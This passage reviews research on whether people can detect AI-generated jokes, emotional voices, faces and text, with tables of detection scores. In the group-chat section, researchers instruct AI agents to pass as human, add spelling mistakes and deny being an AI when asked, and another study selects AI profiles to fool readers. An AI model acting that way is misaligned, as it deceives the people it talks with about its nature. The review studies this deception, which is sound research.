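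Unequal selection also affects the clearest comparison with skilled amateurs. Oogiri is a Japanese game in which players give a comic reply to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 200 prompts from two Oogiri websites, along with their highest-, middle- and lowest-voted replies. It added replies from three models, and four native speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4.

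| Reply | Funniness | Relatability |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, middling votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |

Gemini did almost as well as the middling human players. The winning replies did much better, but each had beaten at least nine others in a public vote, while each model had only one attempt. A fairer test of Gemini's best work would let it make a hundred attempts and have a crowd choose among them.

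Sakabe and colleagues also compared the winning replies with the models' on five qualities besides funniness. The winners' lead was largest on what the researchers call empathy, meaning how easily a reader recognises the situation and the feelings in it. Empathy was also the quality most closely associated with funniness in people's ratings. One prompt asked players to tear up a coupon and say one line. The winning reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" A reader has to work out that an undertaker has handed a mourner a discount on the next funeral, and then sees the awkward scene. GPT-4.1's reply asked whether the coupon now had zero calories, which is unexpected but doesn't evoke a recognisable situation.

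The models also judged humor poorly. People gave an average funniness score of 0.68 to replies taken from an unrelated prompt, while Gemini gave them 3.29. Ajayi and Mitra try to avoid such errors by making their AI judges identify the comic techniques in each joke before choosing a winner. On a sample of difficult pairs, they found that the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

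### Surprise, context and the teller

Humour is a different test from comfort because predictability ruins a joke but not necessarily a condolence. Sakabe and colleagues draw on a 1972 theory in which a joke first presents something that doesn't fit and then lets the listener discover how it does. Novelty can supply only the part that doesn't fit. Discovering how it fits depends on what the teller and listener both know, which for the coupon joke includes how shops treat regular customers and why a funeral home shouldn't do the same.

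Authorship also matters less for a joke than for a condolence. People pass jokes on without knowing who made them up, so readers have little reason to wonder whether a person wrote a one-liner. In stand-up comedy, though, the audience wants to know who is talking. *Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five comedians, including a male kindergarten teacher who built his act around other people's surprise at his job. The same lines would mean less from someone who had never taught kindergarten. Delivery matters too, and the comedians described pausing after a punchline to give the audience time to laugh. Gorenz and Schwarz mention an experiment in which readers found written jokes funnier when researchers attributed them to the comedian Chris Rock, perhaps because the readers could imagine him telling them.

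Professional comedians were much less impressed by AI jokes than the raters were. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops in 2023 with 20 performers who already used AI in their work. After 45 minutes of writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, most thought the tools had failed as creative aids. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Participants complained that the output lacked a point of view and life experience, and that safety filters blocked material about their own communities. Some found a use for the tools, and one said the details in the output had given them ideas.

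These workshops took place within months of Gorenz and Schwarz's study, and some of the comedians used the same model, GPT-3.5. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because raters compared single lines with lines from amateurs or from *The Onion*, while the comedians wanted something they could perform under their own names. A line that makes a stranger smile once may be useless to a performer who needs an hour of material that nobody else could deliver. Gorenz and Schwarz chose lay raters deliberately, because comedy is mostly meant for ordinary audiences and experts attend to structure that others don't notice. The ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people will enjoy a joke in passing than of whether AI can sustain an act, which the comedians were better placed to judge.

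In an interview for *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024), Gorenz concluded more broadly that writing a really good joke doesn't require feeling amused by one. GPT-3.5's results support this if, as Gorenz assumes, the model felt no amusement. The Oogiri ratings suggest that jokes are harder to write when they depend on knowing what a situation feels like from the inside, but the ratings can't show whether a model would need feelings of its own to write them or just a better grasp of other people's.

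### A comedian that admits to being a machine

Huang and colleagues tried giving an AI comedian its own point of view by instructing a small GPT-4 model to joke about being an AI. In one joke, it had read every dad joke ever written, which made it "basically fluent in disappointment". For comparison, they simply asked the same model to host a talk show with jokes, and it produced routines on topics such as going to the supermarket for milk and coming home with 37 other things. The 32 participants watched both acts online, in varying order, and rated the AI persona funnier, at 4.89 against 3.72.

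The instructions for the act with the persona also included comic techniques that the researchers had collected from 50 stand-up videos, a structure for each joke, and pauses after punchlines. Several participants complained that the plain version rushed from joke to joke or didn't connect them. Better timing and construction could account for much of the gap. To isolate the effect of the persona, an experiment would need to give both acts the same techniques.

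Participants' comments do suggest that the persona mattered. Nearly half criticised the plain version for imitating a human, and one found its effort to be relatable "very forced". A joke about buying milk implies that the speaker buys milk, but the audience knew it didn't, because the screen read "AI Talkshow" during both acts. The machine persona did not claim to live like a human. Participants also rated it warmer and, oddly, more humanlike than the plain version.

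Because both acts openly came from an AI, the experiment did not measure whether disclosure makes comedy more or less funny. It does show that jokes can still be funny when people know they come from an AI, and can even be about that fact, so an AI comedian doesn't need to pass for a person. But participants grew tired of the AI's jokes complaining about how people treated it, and some disliked jokes about people in distress. In one, a user came online in tears at two in the morning because a boyfriend wouldn't text back, and the AI suggested rebooting him. One participant objected that they would not trust an AI with the emotional needs of someone in that position.

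## Can people hear or see that an emotion is synthetic?

Listeners can pick out some synthetic voices fairly well, but they can barely tell a good clone of a real speaker from a human recording. It is less clear whether emotion makes the task easier or harder, because most of the larger voice studies used neutral sentences or did not vary the emotion.

Recognising an emotion is different from recognising its source. A listener may correctly hear that a voice sounds sad without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced it, or may be sure the voice is synthetic and still hear the sadness.

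### How software produces an angry voice or a smile

A text-to-speech system turns a written sentence into sound. Many current systems predict a sequence of short units of speech, much as a language model predicts words, and then convert the sequence into a sound wave. Some services let the user pick an emotion, such as "cheerful" or "furious", from a menu. Others have settings for speed and expressiveness, or respond to punctuation and interjections in the text. Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person, sometimes only seconds long, to produce new sentences in that person's voice.

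*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the flaws that made early systems recognizable as synthetic: unnatural rhythm and intonation, a robotic tone, and breaks between sounds. Newer voices have fewer of these flaws, but their pitch may still vary too little for the emotion, or a pause may fall in the wrong place. They may also lack the tiny irregularities in pitch (jitter) and loudness (shimmer) of human speech.

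Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a description such as "a sad woman". Their portraits may combine a broad smile with eyes that don't narrow. Face-swapping software puts one person's face onto another person in an existing video, and has to carry the expression over from frame to frame. It may smooth away small movements around the eyes and mouth or let the lips drift out of time with the speech.

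### Hearing which emotion a voice expresses

In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) tested how well people recognise emotions in synthetic speech. Two Mandarin speakers recorded 20 everyday sentences, such as one about a parcel arriving, in happy, sad, angry, frightened and neutral tones. The researchers then generated the same sentences with the Seed-TTS system. The 38 listeners chose which of the five emotions they heard, so guessing would have given 20% accuracy.

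Listeners were right about 79.8% of the human recordings and 72.7% of the synthetic ones. The gap was large for sadness (81.9% against 69.9%) and fear (69.5% against 61.1%), but small for anger and happiness. Sadness and fear may depend more on slight changes in pitch and timing, which are harder to synthesise than a raised voice.

The synthetic emotions sounded just as strong as the human ones but less natural. On a seven-point scale from "highly synthetic" to "very natural or human-like", synthetic clips averaged about 4.0 and human clips about 5.5. Listeners could therefore probably have identified the source of many clips, but Fan and Liu did not ask them to. Clips with more jitter and shimmer sounded more natural, but adding these irregularities might not make a synthetic voice convincing, because human recordings may have more of them along with many other natural features.

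A later experiment with cloned Mandarin voices, *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), found that listeners recognised happiness, sadness and anger more accurately and quickly in human voices than in cloned ones. So the earlier near-equal result for anger does not hold for every system.

### Do angry voices fool people most?

The claim that angry synthetic voices are the most deceptive comes from *Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025), a study in which 75 American listeners judged whether emotional speech was human or AI-generated. For the human clips, four actors said "Kids are talking by the door" in calm, happy, sad and angry tones. The researchers generated matching clips with four voices from two commercial services. Participants first rated the voices without being told anything about AI, then sorted all 32 clips into "human" and "AI", replaying them as often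 as they liked.

Listeners correctly identified 85.6% of the human clips but only 55.2% of the AI clips. This gives a d′ of about 1.2, so they could tell the two apart to a useful degree, but they leaned strongly towards answering "human". They were even less accurate on AI clips that they perceived as angry.

Bruder and colleagues speculate that people still expect synthetic voices to sound robotic or unemotional, so an angry one seems human. In its press release, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025) also said only that this "may" explain the result. The experiment didn't measure listeners' expectations, so it can't confirm the explanation.

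*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people take expressive speech as a sign of a human speaker. In the study, 22 people heard the openings of scam phone calls, with two men and two AI voices each reading their scripts in a calm and an urgent tone. Listeners often said they answered "human" because the speech was expressive, with one citing an "authentic, expressive, and nuanced delivery", and they took flat speech as a sign of AI. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips but only two of the four calm ones. That is a difference of just two clips, however, and the same assumption should have helped listeners recognise the urgent human recordings, yet they most often labelled two of those four as AI and were evenly split on a third.

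The result with angry voices has at least two other possible explanations. Anger may be easier to synthesise than sadness, as Fan and Liu's recognition scores suggest. The result may also depend on how Bruder and colleagues grouped the clips. They used the emotion each listener perceived rather than the one the voice was meant to express, and a clip good enough to sound angry may also be good enough to sound human. When they grouped clips by intended emotion, both anger and happiness changed the gap between human and AI voices, so anger may not be special.

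The AI clips also date from December 2022. Listeners who have since spoken to expressive voice assistants may no longer expect a machine to sound flat, so the effect could have weakened or disappeared.

### What the larger voice studies measured

The best-known recent voice studies provide little evidence about emotion. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used recordings of 220 people reading sentences and answering questions, along with clones of their voices, but did not vary the emotion. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used neutral sentences. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game with clips from 138 synthesis systems and compared the systems by technology, not emotion.

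The table shows how well listeners in these studies distinguished AI voices from human ones. The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages across individual listeners, and the others are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Emotion in the speech | Listeners | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruder and colleagues | Four emotional tones | 75 | 55.2% | 14.4% | 1.19 |
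| Barrington and colleagues | Not varied | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | Neutral | 50 | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | Neutral | 50 | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Müller and Choong | Not varied | 1,768 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |

Bhatti and colleagues also reported a d′ close to zero. They let people answer "unsure" and counted those answers as wrong, which can explain why average accuracy was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would average the same score.

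In two experiments by Lavan and colleagues, how well listeners could detect AI voices depended on how the voices were made. Both experiments used the same 40 human recordings and ElevenLabs software. One group heard the recordings alongside voices that the software had invented, and the other heard them alongside clones of the human speakers. Listeners distinguished the invented voices from the human ones quite well but could hardly distinguish the clones at all. The clones also made people doubt the real voices. Listeners called the human recordings "human" 81% of the time when they heard them with invented voices, but only 62% of the time when they heard them with clones.

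Barrington and colleagues also used ElevenLabs clones, but their listeners did much better, with a d′ of 0.73 against 0.10. They had heard two real and two synthetic examples beforehand, which may have helped. Lavan and colleagues also used read sentences and removed breaths and other noises from both the human and AI clips, which left listeners fewer cues. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous answers, and found that people judged unscripted and longer clips more accurately. Emotional conversation is normally spontaneous too, so tests with short, cleaned-up sentences may understate what people could notice in it.

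The clones still preserved the speaker's identity well. In a separate test, listeners who heard a real voice followed by its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. This matters for emotional deception because a caller who sounds like a frightened relative gives the listener a personal reason to respond.

Müller and Choong's results show a similar difference between systems. Players recognised 71.2% of all synthetic clips but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which reduces d′ from 0.92 to about 0.65. The players also had two advantages over a person receiving an unexpected call, because they had chosen to take part in a detection game and it told them after each clip whether they were right.

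The highest accuracy in the recent voice research comes from Yoon and colleagues (2026), whose 36 Korean listeners were right in 75.4% of trials, according to Ramos. If each listener counts as one observation, the true figure could be between about 59% and 87%. Ramos does not report separate results for emotional speech, so this overall accuracy does not show that people can hear when an emotion is synthetic.

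### Hearing a difference without using it

People may hear something different in a synthetic voice and still misjudge whether it is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners identified fully synthetic speech less often than chance, but their ratings of qualities such as expressiveness and how mechanical the speech sounded varied with the type of speech. They apparently heard a difference but either ignored it or attributed it to the wrong source. Similarly, in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without making them better at identifying it.

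*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* also argues that playing clips in isolation makes people look better at detection than they are in everyday life, where other information affects their judgment. This seems plausible, but the experiment gives it only limited support, because adding cues about whether to trust the source did not significantly change accuracy.

The words can also influence how human a voice sounds. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) describes a study by Wester and Larrouy-Maestri in which people who knew no German listened to German speech. These listeners rated the synthetic voices as more human-like than native speakers did, but could still generally tell synthetic voices from human ones. The content of the speech made no difference to them, presumably because they couldn't understand it. Listeners who understand the words may notice that an affectionate tone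 doesn't suit them, or may focus on the message and pay less attention to the sound.

### Faces that show emotion

The most direct evidence on emotional faces is a University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions* (Lawrence, 2025). Lawrence compared photographs with images from a version of Stable Diffusion. The faces were of Asian, Black and White men and women expressing anger, fear, happiness or sadness.

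Participants in the first study were good at detecting AI faces overall, especially those of men and people of colour. They also leaned towards answering "AI" for every group except White men, which makes viewers more likely to mistake genuine photographs of women and people of colour for AI. Lawrence mainly highlights differences in detection by race and gender, so the study does not support a simple rule such as synthetic anger being harder to spot than synthetic happiness.

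A second study asked people to rate the emotions in the faces. The AI versions generally looked less intense than the photographs, and viewers identified the intended emotion less accurately. The exception was angry Black women, who looked angrier in the AI images and whose anger viewers recognised more easily. Lawrence interprets this as the generator reproducing a racial stereotype. This exception also means that people cannot rely on weak expression as a sign of AI.

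Participants in this thesis detected synthetic faces more reliably than those in other studies. Ramos's review includes an experiment by Sarno and colleagues (2026) in which 166 American adults identified AI faces less accurately than chance. In another, by Chow and colleagues (2026), 250 people averaged about 61% accuracy. Differences between the image generators probably explain much of the gap, since an image with obvious flaws is easy to identify whatever emotion it shows.

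Chow and colleagues also found that some people were consistently better than others. People who keep doing well probably have some ability that others lack, but a high score on one short test is weak evidence of skill because scores can vary widely by luck. Bruder and colleagues' listeners, for example, scored between 19% and 100% on 16 AI voice clips, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, and a habit of answering "human" would spread the scores further.

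Face-swapped videos can lose some of the emotion in the original. When researchers used software to measure expressions in face-swapped videos and the authentic versions, the swaps showed less emotion overall and less negative emotion. Viewers also responded less strongly to the swaps, and weaker responses were associated with greater belief in the video's credibility. This is only an association, but it suggests that muted emotion doesn't necessarily make people suspicious and that they may even find a calm speaker more believable.

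### Believing that an emotion is fake

People can respond differently to a real expression when they believe it is fake. In 2023, Eiserbeck and colleagues showed 30 people real faces, told them that some might be deepfakes, and recorded their brain activity. According to Medical Xpress' *Deepfake smiles matter less* (2023), smiles that participants believed were fake seemed less intense to them, drew weaker brain responses within the first 350 milliseconds, and took longer to evaluate. Angry faces had the same effect whether or not participants believed they were real.

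This experiment predates current image generators, but its result doesn't depend on image quality, because the faces were real. The difference may arise because a smile is welcome mainly if someone means it, whereas it is safer to react to an angry face before questioning it. But with only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on angry faces.

Fan and Liu found a different pattern for voices. They played a mix of human and synthetic clips to 53 people, telling about half that every clip was human and the rest that every clip was AI. Those who believed the voices were human trusted them 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale and were about 15 points more willing to follow the speaker's advice on a 100-point scale. The label affected trust most when the voice sounded angry.

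The two findings are compatible because an angry face can attract attention without earning trust. Fan and Liu's experiment also used angry voices to criticise a project or ask for a donation, but sad ones to announce a schedule change or give personal advice. People may particularly object to criticism or requests for money from a machine, whatever its tone.

### Is a voice easier to identify than a face or a text?

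Recent studies have found that people detect synthetic voices better than synthetic images or text. All three voice results in Ramos's review were clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Müller and Choong cite an earlier analysis of 56 studies that also found that accuracy was highest for audio, at 62%, compared with 55.5% across all types of material.

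The choice of AI system can matter more than the type of material. Lavan and colleagues' listeners were right about 70% of the time when the AI voices were invented and about 52% of the time when they were clones. With 50 listeners, only the first figure would count as clearly above chance by Ramos's method. Listeners' sensitivity (d′) for clones was 0.10, lower than the 0.18 for written replies in the couple-therapy experiment. How well people detect AI images also depends on the system. In a study by Högemann and colleagues (2025) that Ramos includes, people recognised 63.7% of AI-generated landscapes, buildings and interiors overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

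The studies also differed in what participants knew. Barrington and colleagues gave listeners examples, and Lavan and colleagues told theirs beforehand that some voices were synthetic. Some participants in the text studies had no warning that AI might be involved. Comparing prepared listeners with unsuspecting readers may make synthetic voices seem easier to identify than they are.

Groh and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by presenting the same real and fabricated political speeches in different forms. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* reports that people were worst at telling real speeches from fakes when they had only a transcript, and that fakes were harder to spot when the voice came from a text-to-speech system than when an actor performed it. According to Barrington and colleagues, audio alone was also harder than video with sound, for which accuracy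 was at least 80%. More information therefore helped, but the speakers were well-known politicians, so viewers could compare each speech with how they remembered that politician talking and moving. They couldn't do this with an unfamiliar caller or the voice of a new companion app.

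## Which signs give AI away, and why do people miss them?

AI-written text usually contains signs of its source, but people rarely use them. They pay attention to features that reveal little or mislead them, and they tend to assume that a person wrote whatever they like best. Most of the evidence comes from text, the type of material whose source people are worst at identifying.

### An undisclosed AI in a group chat

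In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Lixiang Yan and three colleagues placed AI agents in live group chats without telling the 786 participants. Each group of three included zero, one or two agents, and every member appeared under an ordinary name such as Kevin. The groups had ten minutes to work on a task by text. Some ranked items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in winter, some debated whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and others made up a film plot.

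The researchers instructed the agents to pass as human by writing short, casual messages with some lower case and spelling mistakes, and by denying being an AI if asked. Software also paced the agents, checking the chat about every 25 seconds and posting roughly half the time.

After the chat, participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure", which gave 1,572 judgments. They answered "AI" in 217 of the 685 judgments about AI teammates, a hit rate of 31.7%, and in 245 of the 887 judgments about human ones, a false alarm rate of 27.6%:

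d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) ≈ −0.477 + 0.594 ≈ 0.117

The margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.26, so people may have been slightly able to tell their teammates apart, but not well enough to be useful. The percentages are shares of all judgments, including the 16% that were "not sure". Leaving those out raises the two rates to about 38% and 33% but hardly changes d′.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that all participants were poor at detection. Their data can't establish this, because each person judged only two teammates, far too few to identify a skilled judge.

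The transcripts nevertheless contained plenty of information to distinguish the AI from the people. The researchers measured ten features of each teammate's messages, such as word choice and reply time, and fitted a statistical model to pick out the AI. They tested it on 149 groups of two people and one agent, and it reached an AUC of 0.983 on groups held out from fitting.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for answering "AI" changes. It equals the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen AI teammate as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Under the standard model of detection, the participants' d′ of 0.117 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, while the statistical model's AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 3. When used to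 pick the AI in each group of three, the statistical model was right 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The model learned from hundreds of labelled examples, whereas participants didn't know that an AI might be present and never found out during the task whether they were right. The model could also count words across a whole conversation, which nobody can do while chatting. It learned how these agents wrote under these instructions, so it might fail on a different system. Although its success shows that the signs were there, an attentive person might still have been unable to find them.

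### What the AI did differently, and what people noticed

The table compares the features that distinguished the agents with those that swayed participants. Each figure, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how the odds change when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The middle column covers groups with two people and one agent, and the last column covers all groups.

| Feature of a teammate's messages | Odds that the teammate was an AI | Odds that people answered "AI" |
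|---|---|---|
| More conversational style | × 10.8 | × 0.79 |
| More positive tone | × 3.1 | No reliable change |
| More varied vocabulary | × 1.5 | No reliable change |
| More function words | × 0.25 | No reliable change |
| Slower replies | No reliable change | × 0.81 |

The agents used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but") than people did. They also had a more positive tone and a more varied vocabulary. Participants' answers did not reliably follow any of these differences.

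A conversational style was the strongest sign that a teammate was an AI, but participants took it as a sign of a human. It probably distinguished the agents because the researchers had told them to write casually in at least 90% of their messages, and they overdid it. Agents with different instructions might not show this sign at all.

Participants were also more suspicious of teammates who replied quickly, even though the software had slowed the AI agents down. Speed can give away an ordinary chatbot, which can produce a paragraph in seconds, but any developer can add a delay, so reply speed is a poor long-term guide.

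The participants' explanations, which averaged about 12 words, suggest that most of them judged by a general impression. In around 60% of the comments, they said little more than that the teammate seemed human or wrote fluently. Words such as "fast", "repeating" and "script" were typical of comments by people who suspected an AI. But humans working against a ten-minute limit also reply fast and repeat themselves.

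Participants rated AI teammates as seeming slightly less human than human teammates, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. They may have sensed a difference without being able to identify the AI correctly. The lower ratings could also reflect the agents' behavior, because the researchers had told about half of them to be contrary. Participants trusted supportive agents slightly more than human teammates (5.57 against 5.47) and contrary agents much less (4.87), so they may simply have disliked teammates who argued with them.

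People may also miss the signs because it doesn't occur to them to look. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared passages of moral reasoning and then said what kind of author they thought had written each one. Only seven people (2.5%) guessed without prompting that some were by an AI. Participants in the group chats had a similar disadvantage because they had to look back on a conversation they had treated as ordinary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because readers in the couple-therapy experiment knew what they were looking for and still did little better than chance.

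People can identify AI text when it differs from human writing in ways they recognise. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* recognised 112 of 160 chatbot answers and mistook only six of 160 human answers for a chatbot's, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that experts in medicine and the humanities could identify ChatGPT's essays, largely by their style. Neither study involved emotional writing.

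Readers may occasionally respond to something that the usual measurements miss. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with the same chatbot's help, and warned 12 of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges shown one piece from each group chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. But with so few writers, two or three who happened to write more naturally could have produced the whole difference.

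### A formula that one reply can't reveal

The order in which a comforting reply does things is another sign that AI wrote it. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The replies came from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and people with a background in psychology. Independent raters scored the three models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and the human replies 3.71.

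Annotators then marked each phrase with one of ten tactics. These included paraphrasing the problem, validating the person's feelings, giving advice, asking questions and disclosing a similar experience. The models' tactics tended to follow this sequence:

1. The reply may open with an expression of sympathy, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. It restates the problem and assures the person that their feelings are reasonable, sometimes more than once.
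3. It gives advice and information, and relates them to the person's situation.
4. It adds reassurance, encouragement or a more hopeful way of seeing the problem.
5. It returns to advice, and may go through the last two steps again.

This template fit 83–90% of the models' replies, compared with 40% of the human replies. None of the three models' replies disclosed a similar experience, while 17% of the human replies did.

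Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they also tested it on replies by newer versions of the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) to another 1,000 posts. The template fitted 60–83% of these replies, but only 6% of the top-rated Reddit replies of at least 100 words to the same posts. About two-thirds of the Reddit replies disclosed a personal experience. A language model marked the tactics this time, so some labels may be wrong, but the gap is too wide for occasional errors to explain.

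The formula is hard to recognize in a single reply because a considerate person might take any of the same steps. For example, 91% of the writers with a psychology background also paraphrased the problem. Readers would need to see several replies by the same author to tell whether they all begin that way.

The evidence for AI grows with each reply that fits the template. Suppose a reader knows the template and initially thinks that GPT-4 Turbo and a writer with a psychology background are equally likely to have written a reply. The template fits 83.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and 40.3% of the human ones, so a match makes the AI about 2.1 times as likely as the person, a probability of 67%. If five replies all match, the odds rise to about 40 to 1 (2.1 to the fifth power). This assumes that, if people wrote the replies, each came from a different person. Five matching replies from one correspondent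 would be weaker evidence, since a trained counsellor may use a formula too.

A single match is much more informative if the alternative is a Reddit commenter, because the template fitted 68.9% of GPT-4o's replies and 6.4% of the Reddit ones. One match would raise the probability that an AI wrote the reply from 50% to about 91%. A single reply can therefore give strong evidence to someone who knows the template and who else might have written the reply, but most readers don't know either of these things.

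Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations, but they did not test this with readers. The pattern may also vary between models. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies and GPT-4o in 55%, although the two models answered different posts. A system that stores a user's preferences could depart further from the pattern, but the study did not cover this.

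### Emotional language that software misreads

AI systems also seem to choose different words from people when they express the same emotion. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, write short social media posts that conveyed ten emotions. Alsadhan then trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to identify the emotion in a post, one using human posts and another using the AI posts.

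Both classifiers worked well on the kind of text they were trained on and badly on the other kind. F1, the measure used here, combines the share of posts with a given emotion that a classifier finds with how often it is correct when it assigns that label. A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier trained on | F1 on human posts | F1 on AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| AI posts | 0.21 | 0.77 |

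The AI posts must have expressed each emotion consistently for the second classifier to learn to recognise it. But the patterns it learned did little to help it recognise emotions in human posts.

The experiment's instructions probably explain part of this gap. Alsadhan told the models not to name the emotion or use a close synonym, whereas people online often write that they are sad or furious. A classifier that relied on such words would find few of them in the AI posts. One trained only on posts without them would not have learned to link them to emotions in human writing. Letting the models name the emotion in some posts would show how much of the gap remains.

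Some of the AI posts also used oddly cheerful words. A word-counting program rated the tone of angry posts by people at 1 on a scale where 99 is most positive, but rated GPT-4o's angry posts at 93 and DeepSeek's at 94. DeepSeek's sad posts scored 96, compared with 1 for people. This fits the positive tone of the agents in the group chats, but not every model showed it. Sad posts by Jais, a model developed for Arabic, scored only 3. Because the program counts words, it may also have scored sarcasm as positive. For example, a model that can't express anger directly might write "Wonderful, another delay", which a human reader would not take as happy.

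For the same reason, the classifiers' failure shows that the wording of AI writing differs, not that people misunderstand the emotion in it. These differences are easy to remove. Another of Alsadhan's classifiers, which sorted posts by source, recognised 95% of the original AI posts but only 34% after a paraphrasing tool rewrote them.

### Mistaken ideas about how machines write

People had wrong assumptions about AI writing before ChatGPT. In the six experiments mentioned earlier, from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 participants to judge whether a person or an AI had written profiles for dating, job-seeking or renting out a home. The participants' accuracy was close to 50%, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, which suggests they shared mistaken rules rather than guessed.

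When explaining some of their answers, participants cited stories about family and life experience, first-person pronouns, and a warm, genuine tone as signs of a human author. They associated impersonal or monotonous writing with AI. People don't always know why they made a judgment, so the researchers also compared features of the profiles with participants' answers and with each profile's true source.

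Readers were more likely to suspect an AI when a profile was repetitive or made no sense, and AI profiles did have these faults more often. Readers were also more likely to answer "human" when a profile used first-person language or discussed family, but these features were not reliably more common in human profiles.

Readers got a few rules backwards. Grammatical problems raised by 5% the odds that readers would answer "AI", but profiles with such problems had 15% lower odds of coming from an AI. Readers also associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, though both were more common in human writing. The newer models in Alsadhan's study also used simpler words and shorter sentences than people did, so associating long words with AI could still mislead readers.

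Readers could have judged the source more accurately by using what they noticed. The researchers asked another 1,300 people whether each profile was repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote it. Labeling a profile as AI-written whenever at least a third of its readers found it repetitive or nonsensical would have been right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly. Part of that gain may come from combining the opinions of two or three readers. Even so, the result suggests that people can notice a useful sign but rely more on a useless one.

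Shared mistakes are also predictable, so others can exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would consider human, then used it to select from the AI profiles they already had, without needing a better language model. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

These experiments tested models that still wrote obvious nonsense, so the specific signs are now mostly of historical interest. The belief that informal, personal writing must be human has lasted longer. Yan and colleagues told their agents to use first-person pronouns, contractions and everyday experiences, and participants in 2026 still took a conversational style as evidence of a person.

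### Liking a text and believing that a person wrote it

Readers also seem to treat quality as evidence of a human author. Porter and Machery (2024) proposed this to explain why people in their poetry experiments did slightly worse than chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the second of those experiments.

Participants read ten poems, five by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. One group of 230 people was told nothing about who wrote them. They rated each poem on 14 qualities, such as how beautiful or moving it was, and then said whether a person or an AI had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time. They called 61% of the AI poems human but only 55% of the human poems. For detecting AI, that gives a hit rate of 39%, a false alarm rate of 45% and a d′ of about −0.15.

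The same readers rated the AI poems higher for quality, at 5.30 out of 7 compared with 4.18 for the human poems. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point a reader gave a poem raised the chance of a "human" answer by 11.5 percentage points, and the increase was almost identical for AI and human poems. This estimate accounts for some readers answering "human" more often than others and for some poems seeming more human to everyone.

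A rough calculation suggests that liking outweighed whatever useful signs the readers noticed. The AI poems' lead of 1.12 points, multiplied by 11.5, would produce about 13 percentage points more "human" answers for them, but the actual difference was only six. If liking affects comparisons between poems as strongly as it affects comparisons between readers, something else about the poems must have pushed readers about seven points towards the right answer.

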